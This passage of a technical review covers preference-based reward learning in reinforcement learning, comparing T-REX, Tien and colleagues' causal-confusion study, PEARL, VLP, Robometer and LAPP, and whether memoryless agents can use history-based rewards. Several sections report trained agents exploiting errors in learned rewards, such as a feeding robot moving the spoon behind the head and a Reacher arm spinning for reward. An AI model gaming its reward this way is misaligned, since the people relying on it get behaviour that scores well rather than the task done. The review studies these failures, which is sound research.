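SURF needs fewer labels because it uses data augmentation and semi-supervised learning, in which a model also trains on unlabelled examples, typically by treating its own confident predictions as labels. If the original labels contain errors, the model may spread them to new pairs.

Cheng and colleagues compared SURF with PEBBLE, the simpler method it builds on, on six tasks with five error rates. SURF did worse on average on all six, and on the walking task its return was 211, against PEBBLE's 692. They conclude that methods designed to work with few labels depend too heavily on the quality of those labels.

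Hindsight PRIOR also uses unlabelled behaviour, but instead of creating more labels, it trains the separate transformer whose attention identifies the important states. The preference labels then only have to train a small per-step network, which should reduce the number of labels needed when the state is complete. This doesn't help with the Key task, because no per-step network can learn it.

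## Does the learned reward hold for new behaviour and new tasks?

Researchers can test a reward model in three increasingly demanding ways. The first uses held-out pairs from the same recordings as the training labels, and the model only has to pick the preferred segment. The second uses new behaviour, which appears once an agent starts to maximise the learned reward and reaches states that are not in the recordings. The third uses new tasks, which have a different goal.

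A reward model can rank every held-out pair correctly and still give the wrong rewards for new behaviour. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) gives the example of a robot that feeds a person with a spoon. Let x be the distance from the mouth to the spoon, positive in front of the face and negative behind the head. A correct reward is −|x|. If the spoon stays in front of the face in every recording, −x gives the same rewards and ranks every pair correctly. But an agent that maximises −x moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head, because at x = −0.3 its reward is 0.3, while the correct reward is −0.3. Tien and colleagues' learned reward encouraged this behaviour.

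Training an agent tends to expose errors in the learned reward, because the agent searches for the highest reward, including where the model overestimates it. Most architecture comparisons on locomotion and AntMaze barely test for these errors, because they use offline learners such as IQL, which stay close to the recorded actions. Two studies of per-step networks let the agent explore freely, and their results were very different.

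### Beyond the best demonstration

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), which learns a reward from a few ranked demonstrations, all mediocre. If the reward captures why one demonstration is better than another, it may also score better behaviour higher than any of them. T-REX cuts random snippets from two demonstrations, labels the snippet from the higher-ranked one as preferred, and fits the reward with the Bradley–Terry model. Some labels are wrong because higher-ranked demonstrations can contain poor stretches, but a dozen demonstrations yield thousands of training pairs.

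For locomotion, Brown and colleagues averaged the outputs of five MLPs, each with three layers of 256 units. Each MLP scored single states, without the actions. They trained the networks on 5,000 pairs of 50-step snippets. The demonstrations came from an agent at early stages of its training and were ranked by true return. The table gives the distance travelled.

| Task | Demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | Agent trained on true reward |
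|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper | 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper | 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Ant | 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant | 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

On Hopper, nine poor demonstrations were enough to nearly match the true reward. On HalfCheetah, the nine worst demonstrations showed a crawling robot, and the new agent learned to crawl faster rather than to run. The method failed on Ant, where, with 40 demonstrations, the agent covered about an eighth of the best demonstration's distance, and the learned reward tracked the true one less closely than on the other two robots.

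For Atari, Brown and colleagues trained nearly the same four-frame convolutional network as Ibarz and colleagues, using 12 demonstrations per game. The agent beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games and scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration in four. In Breakout, the agent scored 221 and the best demonstration scored 32. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would score lower. When paid workers ranked the demonstrations, they agreed with the true order in 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and the agent still beat the best demonstration in five games.

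In Hero, the agent scored 0, although the best demonstration scored 13,235. With demonstrations from novice human players, it also scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge and less than half the best player's score in Ms Pacman. Brown and colleagues note that all three games combine maze navigation with several competing objectives.

An agent can score highly even when its learned reward extrapolates poorly. In Q*bert, the learned reward matched the true one poorly on runs better than the demonstrations, yet the agent scored 32,346, while the best demonstration scored 800. The agent had found a repeatable way to make an enemy jump off the edge, which no demonstration contained. Brown and colleagues plotted predicted against true returns on these better runs, which tests extrapolation more directly than the agent's score does.

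The researchers also helped the learned reward by hiding the score, the number of lives and other displays, such as the car's race position in Enduro. In locomotion, they helped it by adding the benchmark's penalty for effort.

### High accuracy, failed policies

Tien and colleagues tested an MLP with layers of 128 and 64 units on three tasks: touching a target with a two-jointed arm (Reacher), feeding a person with a robot arm, and scratching an itch on a person's arm with a robot arm. To get trajectories of varying quality, they replaced between 0% and 100% of an expert policy's actions with random ones. A script then labelled every pair among 324 trajectories by the true reward, which gave 52,326 labels. These labels all come from one ranking, so they hold much less evidence than the same number of independent labels would.

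| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

These failures came from the learned reward, not from poor policy training. On every task, the learned reward gave a higher total to the failing agent trained on it than to the successful agent trained on the true reward (45.0 against 3.4 on Reacher).

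On Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. Fast rotation was associated with slightly higher reward in the recordings, so the network gave it a small positive weight. This error did little harm on held-out pairs because the recorded speeds were moderate. But the agent could spin the arm much faster than in any recording, and the same weight then produced a large reward.

The HalfCheetah result helps to reconcile these findings with T-REX. Tien and colleagues found that, with at least 7,140 labels, the learned reward for HalfCheetah ranked agents in roughly the same order as the true reward. They attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward velocity, one of the network's inputs. The learned reward therefore extrapolates correctly if it keeps increasing with velocity. On Feeding, the reward has to change direction at the mouth, and the recordings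 contain little behaviour past that point.

More labels raised success on Feeding from 6% with 780 labels to 60% with 52,326, but hardly helped on the other two tasks. Tien and colleagues also tried labelling the agent's new behaviour, as Christiano and colleagues had done. After 50 rounds, held-out accuracy was still high and performance was still poor. Penalising the agent for leaving the recorded behaviour made performance worse, because the agent exploited errors in the penalty too. Tien and colleagues describe the experiment with new labels as preliminary, so it doesn't show that collecting labels during training is generally useless.

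### Irrelevant features and larger networks

In Reacher, the network receives 13 numbers, but the true reward depends on only five of them, three for the gap between fingertip and target and two for the torques. Tien and colleagues found that removing the other eight improved the agent drastically, and that performance fell almost linearly as more of them were left in. In Feeding, removing irrelevant inputs didn't help, because the network was misled mainly by the sign of a relevant input.

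Leaving out relevant inputs can be just as harmful. When the reward model for Feeding had no information about the food, success fell from 97% to 4% because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food. The 97% is higher than the 60% in the table, probably because this test used a larger network.

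Larger networks did not reliably produce better policies. Performance rose steadily with size only on Feeding with all 52,326 labels. With 780 labels, larger networks tended to do worse. Tien and colleagues also measured how far two learned rewards were from the true one, using a distance called EPIC. This distance is 0 for rewards that are equivalent for choosing a policy.

| Reward network | Distance on training states | Distance on states the agent reached |
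|---|---|---|
| Two layers (128 and 64 units) | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Three layers (256 units each) | 0.210 | 0.707 |

The larger network approximated the true reward better than the smaller one where labels existed, but worse where the agent went. Choosing by held-out accuracy would therefore lead to the larger network, which is the wrong choice here. Even that network has only about 135,000 weights with Reacher's inputs, far fewer than the Preference Transformer. However, the networks compared here are all MLPs, and a transformer of the same size may extrapolate differently.

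### Does history add false cues?

A 100-step segment of Reacher contains 1,300 numbers, and the true reward at the last step depends on five of them. An LSTM or a transformer also takes the earlier steps as input, and any number in them could mislead it. Because these networks reuse the same weights at every step, they can't learn a separate false rule for each number, but they can still learn patterns that span several steps.

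Tien and colleagues used recordings in which the proportion of random actions was constant within each trajectory, so jerky movement in the first half would predict a low reward in the second. A sequence model could learn to reward smooth movement and still rank held-out pairs well. An agent could then earn a high reward by moving smoothly to the wrong place. Tien and colleagues cite a similar problem in imitation learning, where policies that received more information performed worse because errors in the expert's actions persisted from step to step.

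The network may also use the length of a recording as a sign of quality. To prevent this, *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), a reward model for robot videos, reduced every video to eight frames.

On the other hand, history can supply missing information. When the input for the feeding task omitted the food, a network that had processed the spoon tipping over could infer that the food was gone. But having the information does not ensure that a network learns the reward. The itch-scratching reward depends on how far the tool has moved since its previous contact, and the MLP received the tool's previous position and force. Its agent still failed with more labels and larger networks, and improved sharply only when the researchers added an input that indicated a successful scratch. A sequence model would have to discover that event in the raw history.

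Tien and colleagues published their code and data, so a direct test would be fairly easy. Researchers could train an MLP, an LSTM and a Preference Transformer on the same pairs, let an agent explore freely with each learned reward, and compare each network's accuracy on held-out pairs with the agent's success at the task. Repeating the test without the irrelevant inputs would show which network relies on them most.

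### Carrying labels over to a new task

A new task normally needs new labels. For robot manipulation, *PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) instead transfers labels from segments of a source task, such as pressing a button, to unlabelled segments of a target task, such as opening a window.

PEARL first measures the distance between every two segments within each task. It then matches the two sets so that segments that are far apart in one task correspond to segments that are far apart in the other. If Tᵢⱼ is the weight of the match between source segment xᵢ and target segment yⱼ, PEARL chooses the weights that minimise

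Σ [d(xᵢ, xₖ) − d(yⱼ, yₗ)]² TᵢⱼTₖₗ.

For each target pair, PEARL averages the labels of the matching source pairs, weighted by TᵢⱼTₖₗ, then rescales the average and rounds it to 0 or 1.

Suppose the source task has a failed, a partial and a successful segment. The partial segment is at distance 1 from the failed one and 2 from the successful one, and those two are 3 apart. If target segments X, Y and Z have the same distances in the same order, the only exact match pairs X with the failed segment and Z with the successful one, so the method labels Z as better than X. But if the middle segment were halfway between the other two in both tasks, the reverse match would fit equally well and reverse every label. Distances alone don't show which segments are better, so the method requires successes and failures to be spread out differently.

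Across eight pairs of source and target tasks from Meta-World, 77% of the transferred labels agreed with scripted ones. A Preference Transformer trained on the transferred labels led to a 76.5% success rate, compared with 91.7% for scripted labels and 38.1% for a simpler transfer method based on direct similarity between trajectories.

A modified Preference Transformer raised this figure from 76.5% to 84.0%. It outputs a mean and a variance for each reward, so a wrong label has less influence. Liu and colleagues credit the gain to modelling this uncertainty, but their version also removes the importance weights, which the agent never uses. Removing them may account for part of the gain.

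The success rate is also a loose measure of how well preferences transferred. When a robot arm had to lift a cube, only 63% of the transferred labels were correct, yet the modified transformer reached 74% success, compared with 69% for an ordinary transformer trained on scripted labels. Both success rates varied by about 20 points between runs. PEARL also requires both tasks to have the same actions. It transfers labels rather than a reward, and trains a new reward model for every target task.

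### Labelling from video and instructions

In *VLP*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a general model that labels pairs of videos according to a written instruction. The model encodes the video frames and the text with CLIP, a network pretrained on a large collection of captioned images. A transformer with cross-attention between the two encodings then produces one score per video, and the Bradley–Terry model compares the scores.

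The training pairs needed no human labels. For 45 Meta-World tasks, a scripted policy produced expert runs, runs that stopped halfway and random runs. If both videos in a pair show the task named in the instruction, the better run ranks higher. If only one does, it ranks higher, even if it is a random run and the other is an expert run. If neither does, the two rank equally.

On five other tasks, VLP's labels matched scripted ones in 97.4% of pairs. With IQL, a reward model trained on 100 VLP labels per task led to 71.0% success, compared with 62.9% for one trained on scripted labels. These five tasks are new only in a limited sense, because they include closing a drawer and opening a window, while the training tasks include opening the drawer and closing the window. Both sets use the same robot and simulator.

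The VLP study also gives some idea of what pretraining contributes. Labelling the pairs with CLIP's own image-text match led to 53.6% success, 17 points less than VLP with the same policy learner, so training on comparisons added something that CLIP's features didn't provide by themselves. VLP's lead came from three of the five tasks, though. On the faucet-closing task, its labels agreed perfectly with the scripted ones but led to 51% success, compared with 60% for CLIP's. Measuring CLIP's own contribution would require training the same network on the 45 tasks from random weights.

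VLP scores whole videos, so an agent still needs a separate reward model for its individual steps. The experiments used offline learners, so they do not test whether VLP would correctly rank an agent's unfamiliar behaviour.

### Inferring a reward from examples

An in-context reward estimator takes example comparisons as part of its input and needs no retraining for a new task. Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, trained a transformer to output

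R(s, a | ξ, ξ′, y),

where ξ and ξ′ are two trajectories from the task and y records which was better. During training, the network practises on many tasks and minimises the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the sums of its rewards. For a new task, its weights stay fixed and only the examples change. A second transformer, trained to act on such rewards, then chooses the actions.

Unlike the Preference Transformer, the model here uses attention over other trajectories to identify the task. The reward itself can still depend only on the current state and action. An ordinary MLP can't identify the task this way because it has no input for the other trajectories.

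Dong and colleagues tested the method with synthetic labels on a grid with a hidden goal and on a robot arm that has to reach a point in space. On the arm task, the resulting policy clearly outperformed the recorded behaviour when that behaviour was of low or medium quality. It also beat an agent trained from scratch on the true reward for 1,000 episodes. The new tasks came from the same family as the training tasks, so the model didn't have to infer an unfamiliar kind of goal.

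It is unclear how much the model learns from the preference itself. One choice between two trajectories can at best halve a set of equally likely goals. The trajectories can narrow the set much further, because they come from partly trained policies, which tend to head for the goal. Reversing the label in the examples would show whether the inferred reward changes with it.

### Reward models built on pretrained video and language networks

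Robometer starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, a pretrained transformer for images and text with about four billion weights. Liang and colleagues trained it on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. The model takes an instruction and one or two videos. It uses a special token after each frame of the first video to estimate progress from 0 to 1, based only on that frame and earlier ones. When given two videos, it uses another token after both to predict which one better completes the task.

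The training loss adds up errors in progress, success and preference. In an expert video of eight frames, the progress target for the fourth frame is 4/8 = 0.5. Nobody knows the right progress value for a failed attempt, but the model can still learn that it is worse than a successful one. Other pairs compare a video that matches the instruction with one of another task, or a normal video with a version that partly runs backwards. These pairs need no extra human labels.

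Robometer predicts preference and progress with separate final layers on a shared network, rather than calculating the preference from the progress estimates as the Bradley–Terry model would. The comparisons therefore influence the agent's reward only through the shared network, and the model could rank one video higher while estimating more progress for the other. Still, Liang and colleagues report that adding the preference loss helped the model distinguish good from poor attempts, even when they trained it only on expert demonstrations.

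Robometer's rewards had a 14% higher rank correlation, on average, than those of earlier models in six new scenes at three institutions and on other benchmarks. Robometer was also 32% better, in relative terms, at telling successful attempts from poor ones. Liang and colleagues also used it for reinforcement learning on real robots, both from recordings and with the robot collecting new experience. Across their policy-learning experiments, success rates were 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative. The experiments in which the robot collected new experience are the most relevant to new behaviour, because the robot could reach states outside the recordings.

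We can't attribute these gains to the transformer architecture alone, because Robometer also differs from the small reward models in pretraining, data and loss. Training the same network from random weights on the same trajectories would show what pretraining adds. To test whether history helps, one could keep the pretrained network but base each progress estimate on the current frame alone. If that version did as well on new scenes, the advantage would come from recognising objects and instructions rather than from using earlier frames.

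## Can an agent without memory learn from a reward that has memory?

An LSTM or transformer reward model can give the same state and action different rewards after different histories. But in most of the offline comparisons, the agent that trains on those rewards has no memory, because its policy and value functions receive only the current state. Such an agent can still learn well if the task doesn't require memory, but otherwise even a perfect reward doesn't help.

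### One state, two histories

Suppose an agent stands at a junction between a treasure and a coin. The treasure is worth 10 if the agent has picked up a key and 0 if it hasn't, and the coin is always worth 6. The state records only the agent's position, and the agent already has the key in half of the recorded visits to the junction.

| History | Value of treasure | Value of coin | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
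| With the key | 10 | 6 | treasure |
| Without the key | 0 | 6 | coin |
| Average over both | 5 | 6 | coin |

A value function that receives only the position learns the values in the bottom row. The agent then always takes the coin and earns 6, whereas an agent that knew whether it had the key would average 8. The agent's choice also depends on the mix of recorded behaviour. If 80% of the recorded visits came after the key, the treasure's average value would be 8, and the agent would always go for the treasure, even without the key.

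Averaging also removes the reason to fetch the key. The junction has an estimated value of 6 with or without the key, so a detour to the key takes time and appears to gain nothing.

The averaging does no harm if the current state reveals the history. In the Key task of Early and colleagues, an agent could always go to the key first and then straight to the treasure. As long as the two parts of the route don't cross, its position shows whether it has the key. In their Lunar Lander task, by contrast, the craft has to rest on its pad for 50 steps and then take off. Its sensor readings at rest are the same at step 10 as at step 50, so a policy without memory can't time the takeoff.

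For IQL, we can say exactly what happens to a history-dependent reward. The reward enters only when IQL fits Q(s, a) to r + γV(s′) by squared error, and the best squared-error fit is the mean. With enough data, a memoryless IQL agent therefore learns the same policy as it would from a per-step reward equal to the average for each state and action. (Exact states rarely recur in a real dataset, so the average runs over similar states, and a large Q network may memorise some single rewards.)

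In the Preference Transformer experiments, Kim and colleagues gave their agents only the current state, yet with human labels these agents did almost as well on locomotion as with the true reward. The agents therefore learned mostly from the average reward for each state and action, which an MLP can represent. History may have helped the transformer learn that average from few labels, but the agents could hardly use how the reward for the same state and action varied with history. One could check this by fitting an MLP to the transformer's rewards over the whole dataset and running IQL on the MLP's output. If the scores stayed the same, only the reward model would need the transformer's memory.

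### Giving the agent the hidden state

Early and colleagues gave their agents the LSTM's hidden state. During training, the reward model sits between the agent and the environment. At each step, it updates its two-number hidden state, outputs a reward and appends the hidden state to the agent's observation. In the navigation tasks, the observation grows from two numbers to four. The hidden state resets at the start of each episode.

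The aim is to make the learned reward Markovian from the agent's point of view. Strictly, appending the hidden state isn't enough, because an LSTM's next hidden state also depends on its cell state, which the paper doesn't mention.

Early and colleagues trained a Deep Q-Network, which estimates the value of each of the five possible moves, for 400 episodes on the navigation tasks. For Lunar Lander, they trained Soft Actor-Critic for 800 episodes. They compared these agents with two kinds of agent trained on the true reward, one with the true hidden state and one without it. The agents without the hidden state did poorly, and since their reward was exact, the missing information must be the cause.

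Among the three LSTM designs, the one with the skip connection produced the best agents. On Timer and Lunar Lander, these agents even beat those with the true reward and the true hidden state. On Lunar Lander, agents learned to land with all three designs and collected the maximum reward of 49 for staying on the pad. The agents with the skip-connection model also earned around 200 for hovering afterwards, while the others almost never earned anything for it.

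Early and colleagues attribute the learned reward's advantage over the true reward to useful errors. The true reward is equal everywhere in the hover zone, but the model gave higher rewards in the upper half, where the craft is less likely to drop out of the zone. It also gave small negative rewards near the edges of the screen, where an episode ends early, and moderate rewards along a funnel from the pad up to the hover zone. They also suggest that the learned hidden state may be easier for an agent to use.

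The scale of the inputs may be part of the reason. The true hidden state is a step counter that runs to 100 in Timer and to 50 in Lunar Lander, while other inputs, such as positions between 0 and 1, are much smaller. An LSTM's hidden state stays between −1 and 1. In Key, Charger and Moving, where the true hidden state also stays small, the learned version did not beat it. The paper doesn't mention rescaling the counters, so dividing them by 100 would be a simple test. The Lunar Lander reward model also had an advantage because its training data came from agents that had already learned from the true reward.

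If the reward model is wrong about the past, this remedy gives the agent both a false reward and a false observation. Early and colleagues ran their best Key model on a handwritten trajectory that enters the treasure zone without the key and stays there. The hidden state gradually drifted into the region that represents having the key, and the predicted reward changed with it. They suspect that the training data contained too few long stays in the treasure zone without the key.

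### Giving the agent the previous reward

Kim and colleagues tried a different remedy in an appendix. They added the model's predicted reward for the previous step to the state and trained IQL's policy and value functions on this longer input. The table gives average scores over eight runs with human labels.

| Datasets | Transformer, state only | Transformer, with previous reward | LSTM, state only | LSTM, with previous reward |
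|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (4) | 83.7 | 76.9 | 71.0 | 51.9 |
| Locomotion without Hopper medium-replay (3) | 83.5 | 84.0 | 75.3 | 64.0 |
| AntMaze (4) | 49.4 | 37.8 | 24.3 | 20.0 |

The transformer's drop in score on locomotion comes entirely from Hopper medium-replay, the dataset on which other studies disagree. On Hopper medium-expert, the extra input raised the average score with both reward models, though by less than the variation between runs. AntMaze is better evidence that the extra input does harm, because the transformer's score fell by 6 to 17 points on all four datasets (two per maze).

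Kim and colleagues expect that IQL is the cause, because its designers assumed a Markovian problem and tuned all its settings for one. This remains a guess, because Kim and colleagues did not retune IQL. Appending a random number instead of the previous reward would help test the guess. If the scores fell just as far, IQL would simply be sensitive to an extra input.

The previous reward could also mislead the policy. In a medium-replay dataset, low previous rewards occur mostly in episodes where the robot moves clumsily. After a single stumble, a policy that imitates recorded actions may therefore copy what a clumsy robot did next. This would fit the large drop on Hopper medium-replay, but nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

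The result doesn't contradict Early and colleagues' finding, because the previous reward and the LSTM's hidden state give the agent different information. At the junction, the previous reward is 0 whether or not the agent has the key. It differs only after the first step in the treasure, when the agent has already made its choice. The hidden state can record the key from the moment the agent picks it up.

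The tasks differ too. D4RL evaluates agents with a Markovian reward, and the state already contains what they need, so memory can help little. A fairer test would append the hidden state of Kim and colleagues' LSTM to the agent's state, ideally on a task that needs memory. The transformer has no hidden state. Its nearest equivalent, the embedding from which it computes the current reward, has 256 numbers, compared with 11 in Hopper's whole state.

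### The double backflip

When the agent and the reward model train together, the agent's behaviour keeps changing, so the reward model has to be retrained. For the Hopper double backflip, Kim and colleagues first let the robot explore for 10,000 steps with a reward for varied behaviour. They then labelled 100 pairs of clips, trained the transformer, and used it to replace the rewards of all past experience in the agent's memory buffer. They repeated this every 10,000 steps, for three rounds. Without replacing the old rewards, the agent would learn from a mixture of old and new ones, and the same step could have a different reward depending on when the robot took it.

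The reward has to keep track of the robot's rotation, but the policy may not need to. A robot in the air can't change its angular momentum, so its speed and spin at take-off largely determine how many turns it makes. The policy can therefore learn to take off hard enough for two turns and then prepare to land, without counting the turns.

### LAPP's gaits and backflip

*LAPP* (Jian, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar loop to a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, with a language model in place of the human judge. GPT-4o mini receives a written description of the desired behaviour and recorded numbers for pairs of trajectories, such as speed, height, tilt and foot contacts, and labels the better trajectory in each pair. Labels for a full training run cost about $2.50 to $3.

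The reward model is a six-layer causal transformer that receives the last eight steps and outputs one reward. The researchers train nine copies, keep the three with the lowest loss on held-out labels and average their outputs. They retrain these networks during learning, on recent trajectories only. The policy is an MLP with three hidden layers, trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and it doesn't receive the transformer's internal state. Its total reward is the learned reward plus a hand-written one.

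| Measure | LAPP | Hand-written reward only | Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per second, when told to step fast | 4.54 | 2.78 | 3.06 |
| Steps per second, when told to step slowly | 1.67 | 2.78 | 2.38 |
| Rotation in a backflip | 360° | 49.0° | 52.8° |

Eureka is an earlier method in which a language model writes the reward function as code. The hand-written reward takes no instruction, so its stepping rate is the same in both rows. All three methods had extra help with the backflip, including prior training in jumping and a lighter robot during training.

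These results show that a memoryless policy can learn from a reward that covers several steps. Measuring a stepping rate takes at least two foot contacts, but stepping faster only means moving the legs faster, which a policy can do from the current state.

Jian and colleagues also replaced the transformer with an MLP that scored one step at a time. The robot then rotated only 57.2° in the backflip and didn't follow instructions about its gait or stepping rate. They attribute this to the MLP's lack of memory, but their experiment changed both the network type and the amount of history. Their transformer can also run on a single step, so testing that version on the backflip would separate the two effects.

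There are other reasons to doubt their explanation. One of the failed behaviours was a bounding gait, in which the two front feet land together and then the two back feet. Jian and colleagues measure it by checking at each moment whether the two feet in each pair are both on the ground or both in the air. That measure needs no history, so the MLP could have represented a suitable reward if its input included the foot contacts. Christiano and colleagues taught Hopper single backflips with an MLP reward model, although Hopper is a much simpler robot.

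Eight timesteps may not be enough to measure a stepping rate. If the controller runs at 50 timesteps a second, a common setting for this kind of simulation, the window covers 0.16 seconds. The robot took a footstep every 0.22 seconds at its fast rate and every 0.6 seconds at its slow one, so the transformer would have to estimate the rate from how the legs move within a single footstep.

For the backflip, the age of the training data mattered at least as much as the network. When Jian and colleagues kept the transformer but drew its labels from the whole training run instead of the most recent part, the robot rotated only 39.6°. Both weakened versions did about as well as the hand-written reward alone.

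Much of what the policy learns probably comes from the hand-written reward. In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a version of LAPP without that reward on four kinds of terrain, and the robot didn't learn to walk usefully. That version's labels agreed with an expert-written reward on only 68% of pairs. Chen and colleagues were testing LAPP as a rival to their own method, and the task was following a commanded speed, not gaits or backflips. Still, their result suggests that LAPP's memoryless policy depends on a second reward that doesn't require memory.

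### The cost of scoring a window at every step

A reward model that reads a window has to process the whole window again for each new step. Published timings are hard to find, but a rough count of multiplications gives an estimate of the computation. On Hopper, the MLP of Kim and colleagues needs about 70,000 multiplications per step. If their transformer's feed-forward network has the usual width, the transformer needs about 180 million for a 100-step window, or about 2,500 times as many. Only the last reward matters, so a careful implementation could cut this to about 27 million.

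The transformer can't simply reuse its earlier results, because each old step moves back one place in the window and gets a different positional embedding. An LSTM needs only one update per step, however long the history.

In the offline procedure, even the larger amount of computation adds little to the total time. Scoring a million recorded steps would take about half a minute at the full theoretical speed of Kim and colleagues' graphics card, and perhaps several minutes in practice, while training IQL on the scored steps took about an hour.

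Online learning is more demanding, because the reward model must score every new step before the agent can learn from it. By the same kind of count, LAPP's three networks need about 28 million multiplications per step, and the simulator runs many robots at once. A window of 100 steps would increase the number of multiplications more than 12-fold. Jian and colleagues note that using history takes more computation, and they use the one-step version of their transformer for simpler tasks such as walking on flat ground.

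A memoryless policy no longer needs the reward model after training. Jian and colleagues ran their memoryless policy on a real Go2 robot, which climbed stairs about 17 cm high. An agent that takes the LSTM's hidden state or the previous reward as input needs the reward model for as long as it operates. A small LSTM adds little computation, but a transformer would have to process its whole window before every action.
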